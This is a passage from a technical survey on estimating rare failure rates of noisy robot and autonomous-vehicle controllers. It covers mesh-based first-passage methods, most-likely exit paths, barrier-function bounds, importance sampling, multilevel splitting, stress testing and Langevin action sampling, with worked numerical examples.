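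Repeating the calculation at different slope noises gives a curve of MFPT against noise. For the wheel, it falls steeply and smoothly on a logarithmic scale as the noise grows from about 1° to 3°. Above roughly 10¹⁴ steps the method stops working, because 1 − λ₂ is as small as the computer's rounding error. The curve has a similar shape for the compass gait walker, a pair of legs joined at the hip that walks downhill without motors. Its MFPT is about 180,000 steps at a slope noise of 0.5°. For 1.0°, one caption in the paper gives 390 steps and another about 20. An exponential law with the squared slope noise in place of ε fits the 0.5° value together with either 1.0° value, with a prefactor of about 50 steps for 390 and 1 step for 20, so these values can't be used to test the law.

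The noise in these curves comes from the terrain. The walkers have no policy, so the curves describe how rough ground causes falls and are not failure rates for exploration. Calculating the exit rate of a noisy policy would require rebuilding the matrix with random actions in place of random slopes.

The cells themselves add noise. A simulated step usually lands between cell centres, so Byl and Tedrake split its probability among the neighbouring centres. They note that this makes the modelled motion slightly noisier. In one dimension with spacing d, the added variance averages d²/6 per step. The toy drone at s = 1 m/s moves about 5 cm per draw, so a 5 cm mesh raises the drone's effective ε by a sixth, lowers H/ε from 7.2 to 6.2 and cuts the estimated mean exit time by more than half.

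### A learned walking policy

Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, applied the matrix method to a neural-network policy. The policy drives a simulated 70 kg two-legged robot with a torso, two thighs and two shins, which walks in a vertical plane. The robot's state just after its left foot lands has twelve independent coordinates. A uniform grid with ten values for each would have a trillion cells, so they meshed only the states the robot reaches. They started from one state, simulated a gait cycle under each possible disturbance, and added the resulting state to the mesh if it was further than a set distance from every existing point. They repeated this from each new point until no new points appeared.

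The disturbances were pushes of 1,000 N on the torso for 0.008 s, forwards or backwards, at either of two moments in the gait cycle. With a push in 60% of cycles, the mesh had 28,757 states and the MFPT was about 32 steps. When Talele and Byl cut the frequency of pushes to 20%, the MFPT rose to about 117 steps. They calculated the second figure by reweighting the transitions already recorded, without running new simulations.

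When pushes became three times rarer, the MFPT rose by a factor of 3.7, so in both cases the robot fell about once per twenty pushes. The failure rate depended almost linearly on the frequency of pushes, as expected if each fall usually results from a single push. Lowering ε has a much stronger effect because it makes every kick smaller instead of making large kicks less frequent.

Talele and Byl turned off exploration noise for these calculations. During training, the algorithm draws torques at random from a learned distribution, but for the analysis they always applied the most likely torques. Including the noise would be difficult because the policy chooses four torques every 0.008 s and a gait cycle lasts about half a second. Each cycle would therefore involve roughly 250 random numbers, whereas the push calculation needed five cases.

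The number of mesh points depends on how widely the robot's states vary under the policy. For this robot, the number grew as if the reachable states filled a space of about 4.2 dimensions, far fewer than twelve. At that rate, halving the distance between points would multiply their number by almost 19. *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gillen and Byl, 2020) describes training a hopping robot with a reward for keeping to a lower-dimensional set of states. Together with noise during training, this reward cut the average mesh from about 2,975 states to 297.

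The calculation can also take a lot of simulation time. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Legged Locomotion Using Unscented Transformation* (Er and Ankaralı, 2022) reports that one step of a similar robot takes up to half a second to simulate. At that rate, a million simulations take more than five days. Er and Ankaralı instead simulated a few carefully chosen noise values and fitted a Gaussian to the outcomes. The fit uses only the mean and variance of the next state, so it can be badly wrong about the tail, which determines how often the robot falls.

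### Learning the eigenvalue instead of meshing for it

The MFPT is also a value function, because it equals a policy's expected total reward when each step before failure is worth one point. Byl and Tedrake noted in 2009 that reinforcement-learning methods for evaluating a fixed policy could therefore estimate it without a mesh, and perhaps on a real robot. Recent papers have developed this idea.

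In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recorded trajectories to estimate the dominant eigenvalue γ, which plays the same role as λ₂ above, and its eigenfunction. The eigenfunction ranks states by safety because, for large t, the probability of surviving t steps from state x is proportional to γᵗ times the eigenfunction's value at x. They used it to choose among candidate actions for a robot arm preparing food. When failures are rare, the estimate of γ must be extremely precise. An error of 0.001 makes an MFPT of a thousand steps indistinguishable from one of a million, and the rimless wheel's eigenvalue would need at least six correct decimal places.

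In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) use an emergency controller that tries to maximise the eigenvalue, assuming the worst choice by a second controller that pursues the task. The second controller then minimises its average cost under probabilities conditioned on the system staying safe forever. They tested the method on a grid world and a simulated car.

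A learned value function can give a lower bound on the mean time to failure, but the bound can be very weak. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a safety filter receives a reward of 1 for each safe step and a large penalty at failure, with later steps discounted by a factor γ per step (not an eigenvalue here). The paper derives the bound from the average of γ raised to the failure time. If the chance of failure is the same at every step, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the mean time to failure. With γ = 0.99 and the rimless wheel's failure probability, even a perfectly learned value function would give a bound of only about 870 steps, while the true mean is 643,600.

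Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, use a model to reduce the data needed. The probability of staying safe for a given time solves a partial differential equation, and they penalise their network wherever its output violates that equation. This spreads information from the boundary into states the network has never sampled. Their equation describes the best possible controller, so it overestimates the probability that any other policy stays safe. Their theorem also assumes noise in every direction.

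### Searching for the most likely exit path

For a machine with dozens of coordinates, looking for one path usually takes less computation than dividing the state space into cells. Alqahtani and Grafke (2020), in *Instantons for rare events in heavy-tailed distributions*, describe how a deterministic optimisation can replace the simulation of many random runs. The optimisation looks for the smallest push that carries the system from the set point to the boundary.

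Write η(t) for the push that the noise supplies, so that the path obeys φ̇ = b(φ) + η. Minimising ½∫|η|² dt gives a second equation,

η̇ = −J(φ)ᵀη,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the drift. For the toy drone J = −1 and η grows by a factor of e every second, as in the exit path described earlier. For other systems, a computer guesses a series of pushes, simulates the path forwards, and then solves the equation for η backwards in time from the boundary. This gives the direction in which to adjust each push. The adjustments continue until the path reaches the boundary and its cost stops falling. If the drift contains a neural network, the backward pass is the same backpropagation that trained it. Each round costs about as much as a few simulated flights.

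With held draws, the toy drone can be solved by hand. Each step multiplies the position by 0.95 and adds 0.05ξ, where ξ is the draw. In the most likely sequence of draws that takes the drone to 0.6 m, each draw is about 5% larger than the one before, and the last is 1.17 m/s. At s = 1 m/s the exponent is 7.02, close to the continuous model's 7.2.

The optimiser may settle on a path to the boundary that is more likely than its neighbours but not the most likely overall. Because the most likely path sets the barrier, this mistake overestimates the barrier and makes the policy look safer than it is. Starting the search from many different guesses reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, especially for a neural network with unknown weak spots. Alqahtani and Grafke show that standard algorithms can also fail to converge when the quantity of interest has heavy tails, and they fix this by changing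 the variable in which they measure that quantity.

The least-action path gives only the exponent of the probability. In *Precise LDT for weak noise theories*, Schorlepp (2025) also calculates the prefactor for a fixed time horizon, using the Gaussian fluctuations around that path. This method also works for drifts without a potential.

*Large Deviations in Safety-Critical Systems with Probabilistic Initial Conditions* (Gomez et al., 2024, revised 2025) extends the search to systems whose starting state is uncertain. Gomez and colleagues tested the method on a collision in space, a nonlinear problem with many coordinates. An object in orbit may be on a dangerous course both because it did not start quite where its operators thought and because disturbances moved it afterwards. Their formula gives the probability density of the starting state, given that the most likely path to the collision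 occurs. They use it to find the most probable starting state, time of impact and deviation along the way. A drone that begins each episode at a slightly random position poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

When the noise is drawn once per episode, the search is for a point instead of a path. For a power grid, *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) looks for the most likely change in the grid's parameters that would cause voltage collapse. It then refines the estimate using the slope and curvature of the collapse boundary at that point. Without this refinement, the estimate can be far off. In the earlier example of parameter noise, the drone runs away if a gain drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3 is negative. The nearest bad value is 0, which gives an estimate of exp(−(1/0.3)²/2), or 0.0039. The correct probability is 0.00043, nine times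 smaller.

### A guaranteed upper limit

The results so far are all estimates, whereas a stochastic barrier function gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. This function, h, is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, and the limit is derived from how h changes on average. Because Gaussian noise generally rules out permanent safety, such limits cover only a finite number of steps, K, as in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025).

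Kaypak and colleagues use a theorem from earlier work with three conditions, which must hold at every step:

- The average of h after the step is at least κ times its present value, for some κ between 0 and 1.
- The new value of h never falls more than δ below that average.
- The variance of the new value is at most σ².

The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps, starting from x₀, is then at most

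F(κᴷh(x₀)/δ, σ√K/δ), where F(a, b) = (b²/(a + b²))^(a+b²) · eᵃ.

Gaussian noise in the state generally violates the second condition, unless h itself is bounded. Kaypak and colleagues therefore prove another version that allows larger falls and adds their probability to the bound. For Gaussian noise the limit becomes

F(κᴷh(x₀)/δ, σ√S/δ) + K·exp(−δ²/2σ²), where S = (1 − κ²ᴷ)/(1 − κ²) for κ < 1.

σ is calculated from the size of the noise and the steepest slopes of h and of the system's response, and δ can be whichever positive value makes the limit smallest.

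These bounds can be extremely loose. For the toy drone at s = 0.2 m/s, with h = 0.6 − x guarding its right-hand limit, the conditions hold with κ = 0.95 and σ = 0.01. With δ = 0.05, the probability of crossing that limit is at most 0.055% over one second and 76% over three. Over a minute the formula gives no information, although the true probability is around 10⁻⁷⁵. The bound is loose because the condition on the average would also hold for a drone that slid steadily towards the limit, as long as h shrank by no more than 5% per step. The bound has to cover that drone too, so it leaves out most of the pull back to the set point.

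The same problem arises with Kaypak and colleagues' own settings. With κ = 0.95 and episodes of 1,000 steps or more, κᴷ is at most 5 × 10⁻²³, so the limit is effectively 1. Most of their experiments use a planning horizon of 25 steps, over which κᴷ is 0.28 and the limit can still be useful.

Jang and colleagues attribute the looseness of such bounds to conservative martingale inequalities, which assume little about the process beyond its average drift. A better function can remove much of this looseness. For the same drone, V = exp(442x²) rises by at most 0.38 per step on average. A standard martingale inequality then bounds the probability of reaching either limit within a minute by (1 + 0.38 × 1,200)/exp(159), which is less than 10⁻⁶⁶. This V works well because its exponent is close to the drone's quasipotential divided by 2ε. Finding such a function for a nonlinear machine is about as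 hard as finding the quasipotential.

The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. Kaypak and colleagues learn both the dynamics and h from data. They show that the condition on the average holds for the real system if the planned action satisfies it with enough margin to cover the model's errors in the mean and spread of the next state. They do not know those errors in advance, so training encourages a margin but does not ensure that it is large enough.

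### From a failure target to a noise budget

A designer often starts with the acceptable failure rate and wants to know how much exploration noise it allows. If the required mean exit time is M and the prefactor is C, solving M = C·exp(H/ε) gives

ε = H/ln(M/C).

C depends weakly on ε, so a few rounds of substitution are enough to find the largest allowed ε. For the toy drone, the slope formula, halved because there are two limits, gives C = √(2πε)/1.2. If the drone may fail once in 1,000 hours, or 3.6 million seconds, the largest allowed ε is 0.0108. Since ε = s²Δt/2 at unit gain, s can be up to 0.66 m/s. Leaving out the prefactor C would have allowed 0.69 m/s, at which the drone would fail more than four times as often as planned.

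| Required mean time to failure | Largest ε (m²/s) | Largest s (m/s) | Distance to the limit in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 0.0191 | 0.87 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0108 | 0.66 | 5.8 |
| 1 million hours | 0.0076 | 0.55 | 6.9 |
| 1 billion hours | 0.0059 | 0.48 | 7.8 |

Raising the target from 1,000 hours to a million requires only a 16% reduction in noise. A small error in the noise estimate can therefore greatly shorten the time a drone lasts. A drone designed to last a million hours at 0.55 m/s would last only 1,000 if its true noise were 0.66 m/s. Other disturbances add to the total noise and so reduce the amount of exploration noise allowed. If wind contributes σ² = 0.01 m²/s to 2ε, the exploration noise allowed by the 1,000-hour target falls from 0.66 to 0.48 m/s.

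Sometimes no controller can meet the target. In an example from Meerkov and Runolfsson's 1987 report, a motor at the hub of a flexible robot arm has to hold the tip within a distance a of its target while random torques act on the tip. The motor and the noise act at opposite ends of a bending arm, so the controller cannot cancel the noise directly. In the notation used here, their limit for a required time T in seconds is

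ε ≤ 5.4a²/ln T,

leaving out the prefactor. For an hour ε can be at most 0.66a², and for a year 0.31a². If the random torques are stronger than that, retuning the feedback will not help, and the designer has to reduce the disturbance, accept a wider tolerance or change the arm. This ceiling does not apply to exploration noise in the hub motor's own command, because that noise enters through the same channel as the control.

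## How is a rare failure rate estimated when only simulation is available?

Many simulators are closed programs. An engineer can set the starting state, supply the random numbers and see whether the episode ended in failure, but can't write down the drift or differentiate it. The engineer then has to estimate the failure rate from the outcomes of simulated episodes, very few of which end in failure when failures are rare.

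### Counting failures

Let p be the probability that one episode ends in failure. Plain Monte Carlo runs N episodes and divides the number of failures by N. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the relative error of the result, meaning its standard deviation divided by p, as

√((1 − p)/(pN)).

When a small failure probability p is estimated as the fraction of simulated episodes that fail, the relative standard error is one over the square root of the expected number of failures. The error is about 10% with a hundred failures and 32% with ten, while a single failure gives little more than the order of magnitude. Estimating a p of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% therefore takes 10¹¹ episodes.

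Even a long run without failures can be weak evidence that the failure rate is low. If the rate is p per episode, the probability of seeing no failures in N episodes is (1 − p)^N, or about exp(−pN) when p is small, which is still 37% after 1/p episodes. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, an engineer needs about 3/p episodes without a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. They point out that it would have to test-drive at least that far. To show with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below one per 100 million miles, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident.

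Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, estimated collision rates by running many simulations and counting the collisions. In each run, a car with a noisy sensor crossed a four-way junction while a second car approached along one of the four roads. When the second car came from the south, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, a rate of 1.45 per million with a relative error of about 3%. The simulations for all four roads took three weeks on a computer cluster.

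### Changing the noise and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws the noise from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are common. Each failed episode is weighted by its probability density under the true noise divided by its density under the proposal. The estimate of p is the sum of these weights divided by N. Its average is exactly p for any proposal that gives some probability to every possible failure.

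For a policy π that draws its actions at random, and a proposal q that draws them differently, Corso and colleagues write the weight of an episode as

w = ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ₋₁)/q(aₜ | sₜ₋₁),

where the product runs over the steps, aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ₋₁ is the state before it. The physics appears in both densities and cancels. An engineer therefore needs the policy's action probabilities, which the controller's own code contains, but not the simulator's equations.

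The most likely exit path gives a good proposal. For example, at s = 0.79 m/s, the toy drone's right-hand limit is about 4.75 standard deviations from the set point, so the chance that the drone is past it at one chosen moment is about one in a million. The proposal adds the most likely sequence of draws from the previous section, which rises to 1.17 m/s, to the ordinary random draws. Half of the simulated flights then end past the limit, each with a weight of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. About 540 flights are enough to estimate the probability to within 10%, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need 100 million.

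In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of proposal on a two-variable system driven by 4,000 random numbers, with event probabilities from 0.19 down to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. They proved that the relative error for a fixed number of samples grows like ε^(−1/4), so the number of samples needed grows like 1/√ε. Halving ε therefore requires 41% more samples, whereas with plain Monte Carlo it roughly squares the number needed. The number still grows because the proposal scatters samples over a distance proportional to √ε around the boundary, but only those within a distance proportional to ε beyond it carry much weight. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the Gaussian across the boundary with an exponential distribution and adjusted for the boundary's curvature. In their example, the relative error then fell as the noise shrank.

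The drone calculation assumes that failure happens at a fixed time. In a long flight, an exit can begin at any time, so the most likely path has many time-shifted copies. Li and colleagues leave such cases out of their analysis. Since the exit rate soon becomes constant, an engineer can instead estimate the probability of an exit during one short window, starting from states recorded in ordinary flight, and scale it up to the full flight.

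### When the proposal follows only one path

If crossing either of the drone's limits counts as a failure, the true probability doubles to two in a million. But if the proposal still pushes only to the right, a flight past the left limit is 9.5 standard deviations from the proposal's centre. Its probability under the proposal is about 10⁻²¹, so no practical simulation will contain one. The estimate is then one in a million, half the correct value, with a misleadingly small error bar.

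The estimator is still formally unbiased, because any left exit would carry a weight of at least 5 × 10¹⁴. Its true variance is about 10¹⁵ times that of plain Monte Carlo, but repeating the simulation would not reveal this, since every repeat would also miss the left exits.

The error can be much larger than a factor of two. In the earlier example with limits at −1 and 1.1, only 1.6% of exits go through the right limit at the lower noise level. If the path search settled on that side, the estimate would be about 60 times too low. Li and colleagues require a single dominating path, a condition they describe as hard to verify in high dimensions.

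*Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory* (2018) discusses fixing this by recomputing the most likely path during each simulated run. A drone that drifted left would then get a push towards the left limit. This restores the best possible decay of the variance, but it requires solving the path problem repeatedly during every flight.

Mixing several proposals is simpler. In the version that Corso and colleagues use, a sample's weight is its true density divided by its average density under all M proposals, whichever one produced it. If one proposal is the original noise, no weight can exceed M, so even a failure that the other proposals miss cannot ruin the estimate. However, the original noise will rarely produce such a failure, so the estimate may still leave it out.

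### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the noise alone and makes copies of the flights that come closest to failure. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score that rises as the drone nears failure, and a series of levels of that score, the last of which is failure itself.
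2. Start many flights and record the fraction that reach the first level before the episode ends.
3. Save the state of each successful flight at the moment it reaches the level. Start the next batch from these saved states, copying them to restore the original number of flights and giving every copy fresh random numbers.
4. Repeat up to the last level, then multiply the fractions.

Suppose there are six levels and one flight in ten reaches each level from the one before. The failure probability is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 flights per level, about 100 reach the next level each time, so each estimated fraction has a relative error of about 9.5%. If the levels are independent, the squared errors add and the product has a relative error of 23%. This takes 6,000 short flights, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need 18.5 million episodes for the same accuracy. In practice the error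 is somewhat larger, because many later flights descend from the same few early ones.

Levels of equal difficulty are not equally spaced. For the toy drone, the difficulty of reaching x depends mainly on x², so the six levels should be at about 0.24, 0.35, 0.42, 0.49, 0.55 and 0.6 m. For an unfamiliar system, *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) lists choosing the levels as one of two practical difficulties, along with estimating the fractions efficiently. Adaptive versions, developed in the 2000s, set each level during the run, for example at the score reached by the best tenth of the flights.

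The accuracy of splitting also depends on the score used to choose which simulated flights to copy. Distance from the set point is a poor score for a drone with momentum, because a drone 0.5 m away and moving inward may be safer than one 0.4 m away and moving outward fast. A score that ignores velocity fills the next batch with copies of flights like the first, and the estimate then depends on the few dangerous flights in the batch.

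Each copy also needs fresh random numbers. Parameter noise is drawn only once per episode, so two copies of a flight would continue identically. The version in *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) samples statistical models of cause and effect instead of flights. It avoids identical copies by randomly altering each one with a Markov chain that keeps it above the current level.

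The advantage appears only when failures are rare. *Numerical computation of rare events* describes a related method that copies or removes simulations according to how well they follow the most likely path. The paper uses it to study how often a disease that normally infects 17.5% of a population infects more than 20%. At the highest noise level, where infections above 20% were common, the method did no better than plain simulation. At the lowest, none of the plain simulations reached 20%, while the copies followed the most likely path up to that threshold.

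The saved states can be reused to compare policies. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) restarts a simulated network from each saved state under several policies, using the same levels for all of them so that any difference in the failure probability comes from the policy. *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (2025) reduces computation by combining detailed simulations with simpler ones that use fewer variables and longer time steps. This method estimated the safety probability of a five-variable system with smaller errors than plain Monte Carlo or splitting with fixed levels.

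### The humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

Splitting needs a score that measures partial progress towards failure, but in 2018 Uesato and colleagues tested a method that used only the final outcome of each episode. They tested it on a simulated humanoid with 21 joint movements. The robot started each episode in a random standing pose and failed if its head dropped below a set height. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, it fell in about one in 110,000 episodes. Running as many test episodes as training episodes would have left a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

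In one study, a network learned to predict the probability that a robot would fall, given its starting pose. The finished robot fell too rarely to provide examples, so the network learned from records of earlier versions of the robot's policy, which were weaker and fell more often. Those versions also acted with added exploration noise, so the network's inputs included how far the policy's training had progressed and how much noise it used. This let one network learn from all the versions together.

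The predictor was first used to find a single fall. The search drew many starting poses, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the robot fell. For the median of five trained robots, this took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Computing time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The failure rate was estimated by importance sampling with the predictor f. Each starting pose drawn was accepted with probability √f. An episode was run from each accepted pose, and if the robot fell, the fall was counted with a weight proportional to 1/√f. Because the same pose sometimes leads to a fall and sometimes does not, using √f gives a lower variance than using f, as it spreads the episodes over more poses.

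Estimating the true rate to within a factor of three, with 95% probability, took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 without it. The 510,000 figure is consistent with simply counting falls. In that many episodes the robot falls 4.6 times on average, and it has about a 5% chance of falling once or not at all, which would make the estimate too low by more than a factor of three. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed from 11,000 to 750.

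Plain testing was also a poor way to choose between policies. Of 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never fell in the test, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor's help was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen without it.

Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 20 million plain episodes, enough for roughly 180 falls, which is good evidence that the predictor did not miss a large class of falls. The check was feasible only because one fall in 110,000 episodes is still a fairly high rate. The method assumes that the finished robot fails in much the same situations as its weaker versions did. If training removed those weaknesses but left or created a different one, the predictor could assign it a very low risk, and the estimate would usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain Monte Carlo,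 which at worst doubles the computation but would catch only fairly frequent failures.

The experiment changed only how often each starting pose occurred. The evaluators neither controlled nor observed any randomness during the episode, so the result does not test how to estimate exits caused by action noise. Estimating those exits requires a proposal distribution that changes how the noise is drawn.

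### Searching for failures without measuring their rate

Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to choose the disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) defines the aim as finding the most likely path to failure. The agent's reward grows with the log-probability of the disturbances it chooses, and the agent receives a penalty if the episode ends safely. With Gaussian noise of fixed size, the search therefore minimises the same quantity as the search for the most likely exit path, but it doesn't need derivatives of the simulator. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, to find likely near-collisions in mid-air.

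Stress testing finds a path to failure but doesn't estimate the failure rate, and it often finds only one kind of path. On a simulated inverted pendulum, Corso and colleagues found that it concentrated on one way of falling over. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) describes the same weakness in greedy searches generally and uses random sampling to find a wider range of failures. It also points out that after engineers repair a policy, the earlier failures no longer represent it, so the search has to continue on the repaired version.

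Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, stress-tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. Plain Monte Carlo found no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which shows only that the collision rate is probably below 0.15%. When a stress-testing agent chose the noise, 94.6% of 300 episodes ended in a collision. Most of these collisions followed a similar pattern, and some of the agent's disturbances did not contribute to the crash.

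They compared stress testing with a diffusion model trained to generate dangerous noise sequences. Only 3.1% of the diffusion model's 300 episodes ended in a collision, but its nine collisions were more varied and came from much more probable noise. Those nine may be more useful than the 284 from stress testing to an engineer who wants to know what is likely to go wrong.

### Learned samplers and the failures they miss

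Wang and colleagues trained the same type of sampler for their road junction. It generates sequences of sensor errors, simulates each, and retrains on the 10% that bring the two cars closest together, so the sequences become more dangerous in stages, as in splitting. They compared it with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a Gaussian to the most dangerous sequences. Because they had more than 1,000 collisions per road from brute-force simulation, they could also measure coverage, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the true variety of failures a sampler reproduces.

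| Second car comes from | True collisions per million runs | Collisions with the diffusion sampler | Coverage, diffusion sampler | Coverage, cross-entropy method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South | 1.45 | 21% | 0.80 | No collisions found |
| West | 22 | 0.94% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

For the south road, the sampler made collisions about 147,000 times more frequent after 16 hours of training on one graphics card. For the north road, it made them only six times more frequent after 90 hours. The cross-entropy method produced more collisions for the north road (1.3%) but covered far less of their variety, so the share of failed episodes is a poor measure of a sampler's quality. Coverage was lowest for the west road, where even the diffusion sampler reached only 0.43.

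Training one sampler on several situations can make this worse. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a single model for all four roads missed failures involving cars from some of those roads, and the remedy was to train a separate model for each road. Training separate models works when the engineer already knows which situations to separate. Measuring coverage also requires a large set of true failures, which nobody can collect for a system that fails once in a billion episodes.

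Estimating the true collision rate from the 21% seen under the sampler's noise requires a weight for each sample, which depends on the density with which the sampler generates it. Corso and colleagues get this density directly, because their learned proposal is a policy with explicit action probabilities. A diffusion model builds each sample in many random steps, which makes the sample's density much harder to calculate. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) treats steering a diffusion model towards failures as an exact form of importance sampling. The weights correct for the steering but not for errors in the model's learned description of the system and its surroundings, so those errors would carry over into any estimated rate.

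*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds an error bound that holds with a stated confidence after a finite number of samples. Cloete and Touchette (2026), in *Stochastic optimisation method for estimating large deviations*, train a network to steer a random process so that a rare event becomes typical, then calculate how improbable the event is from the amount of steering needed. Their method applies to unusual averages over long periods, such as a drone's average power use over many hours, and not to single exits at low noise.

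Reported efficiency gains are hard to compare unless both methods reach the same accuracy. In *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening*, Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026) measured shorter running times for cross-entropy sampling than for plain Monte Carlo on a power grid model, but they caution that their results do not establish equal statistical precision. Uesato and colleagues fixed the accuracy and then counted the episodes each method needed, so their 34-fold reduction in episodes on the humanoid is a fair comparison.

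## What changes when the noise is inside the action sampler?

The toy drone's policy adds Gaussian noise to a velocity it has already computed. When a policy instead builds each action in a series of small random steps, the risk of leaving the safe region depends on the distribution it is supposed to draw from and how closely its sampler follows that distribution.

### Choosing actions by their estimated value

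Let Q(s, a) be a learned estimate of the total future reward if the controller takes action a in state s. A Boltzmann policy draws its action from the density

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α)/Z(s).

The temperature α sets how strongly the policy prefers high-value actions. Dividing by Z(s), the integral of exp(Q/α) over all actions, makes the probabilities add up to one. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes such integrals as often intractable. Z(s) cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of any two groups of actions. It also drops out of the score, the gradient of the log density with respect to the action, which is ∇Q/α.

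Gaussian exploration noise is the special case where Q falls by ½(a − μ)² as the action a moves away from the best command μ. The policy is then a Gaussian with mean μ and variance α, so the toy drone's s² is a temperature. A learned Q can also have several peaks, such as one for each way around an obstacle.

Ki, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics*, draw actions from this density without training a separate policy network. Their method, Langevin Q-Learning, starts from a random action a₀ and repeats the update

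aₖ = aₖ₋₁ + (β/2α)∇Q(s, aₖ₋₁) + √β zₖ,

where β is a step size and zₖ is a fresh standard Gaussian draw. (They write w for 1/α.) Each step moves the action uphill in value and then jostles it. As β shrinks and the number of steps grows, the distribution of the final action approaches the Boltzmann density.

This is the standard model of drift and noise, applied in the space of actions. If each step counts as β/2α units of time, the drift is ∇Q and the noise has variance 2α per unit of time, so α corresponds to the noise intensity ε and −Q to the potential.

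### What an exact sampler would do

Suppose the good actions form one group around the best peak of Q and the dangerous actions form another group around a lower peak. Each group's probability is the integral of exp(Q/α) over the group, divided by the same Z. The ratio of the two is therefore about

(volume of dangerous group/volume of good group) × exp(−gap/α),

where the gap is the difference in Q between the two peaks. With equal volumes, an exact sampler picks a dangerous action with probability of about exp(−gap/α).

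If the gap is 10 and the controller makes 50 decisions a second, the probability of a dangerous choice at α = 1 is e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000 decisions, which is about one every seven minutes. At α = 0.5 it is e⁻²⁰, or one in 485 million, which is about one every 112 days. At α = 2 the policy would make a dangerous choice about every three seconds.

When a robot has many motors, the volumes can matter as much as the gap. If the dangerous peak is twice as wide as the good one in each of 17 directions, its volume is 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times larger. At α = 1 this outweighs the factor of e⁻¹⁰, and the policy picks a dangerous action about 86% of the time. At α = 0.5 it does so about once in 3,700 decisions. For smooth peaks, the volume ratio stays roughly constant as α falls while the exponential factor keeps shrinking, so dangerous actions eventually become rare, but possibly only at temperatures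 lower than anyone uses.

The effect of a temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by five multiplies the gap by five, which has the same effect as dividing α by five. Ki and colleagues scale rewards by 0.2 and set w to 500 in their robot simulations, which is equivalent to α = 0.01 in the original units. A gap of 10 in those units would give a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if the sampler followed the formula.

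### Samplers that stop too early

The exact probability depends only on the gap between the peaks, but the time a sampler needs to reach that probability depends on the valley between them. A run that starts near the wrong peak has to cross the valley to leave, and the average crossing time grows exponentially as α falls.

The sampler follows the slope of the log density, called the score. If the peaks are completely separate, this slope does not depend on their relative weights. Suppose the dangerous peak has a total weight of 1% and density p₂ within its own region. The log density there is log 0.01 + log p₂, and the constant log 0.01 disappears when the sampler takes the slope, so the slope would be the same if the weight were 50%. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) makes this argument and gives an example with two peaks in which plain Langevin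 sampling got the relative weights wrong even with exact scores.

If 1% of a sampler's samples start on the dangerous peak's side and cannot cross, about 1% of its actions are dangerous, whatever α is. At 50 decisions a second, that is one every two seconds instead of one in seven minutes or 112 days. The risk here depends on where the sampler starts. *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models* (2023) similarly shows that once the peaks are separate, Langevin sampling leaves any division of samples between them unchanged.

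Real peaks usually have some connection, so the starting share fades with time. Let τ be the average time a run takes to cross from the dangerous side to the good side. After the sampler has run for a time T, the probability of a dangerous action is about

p + (p₀ − p)·exp(−T/τ),

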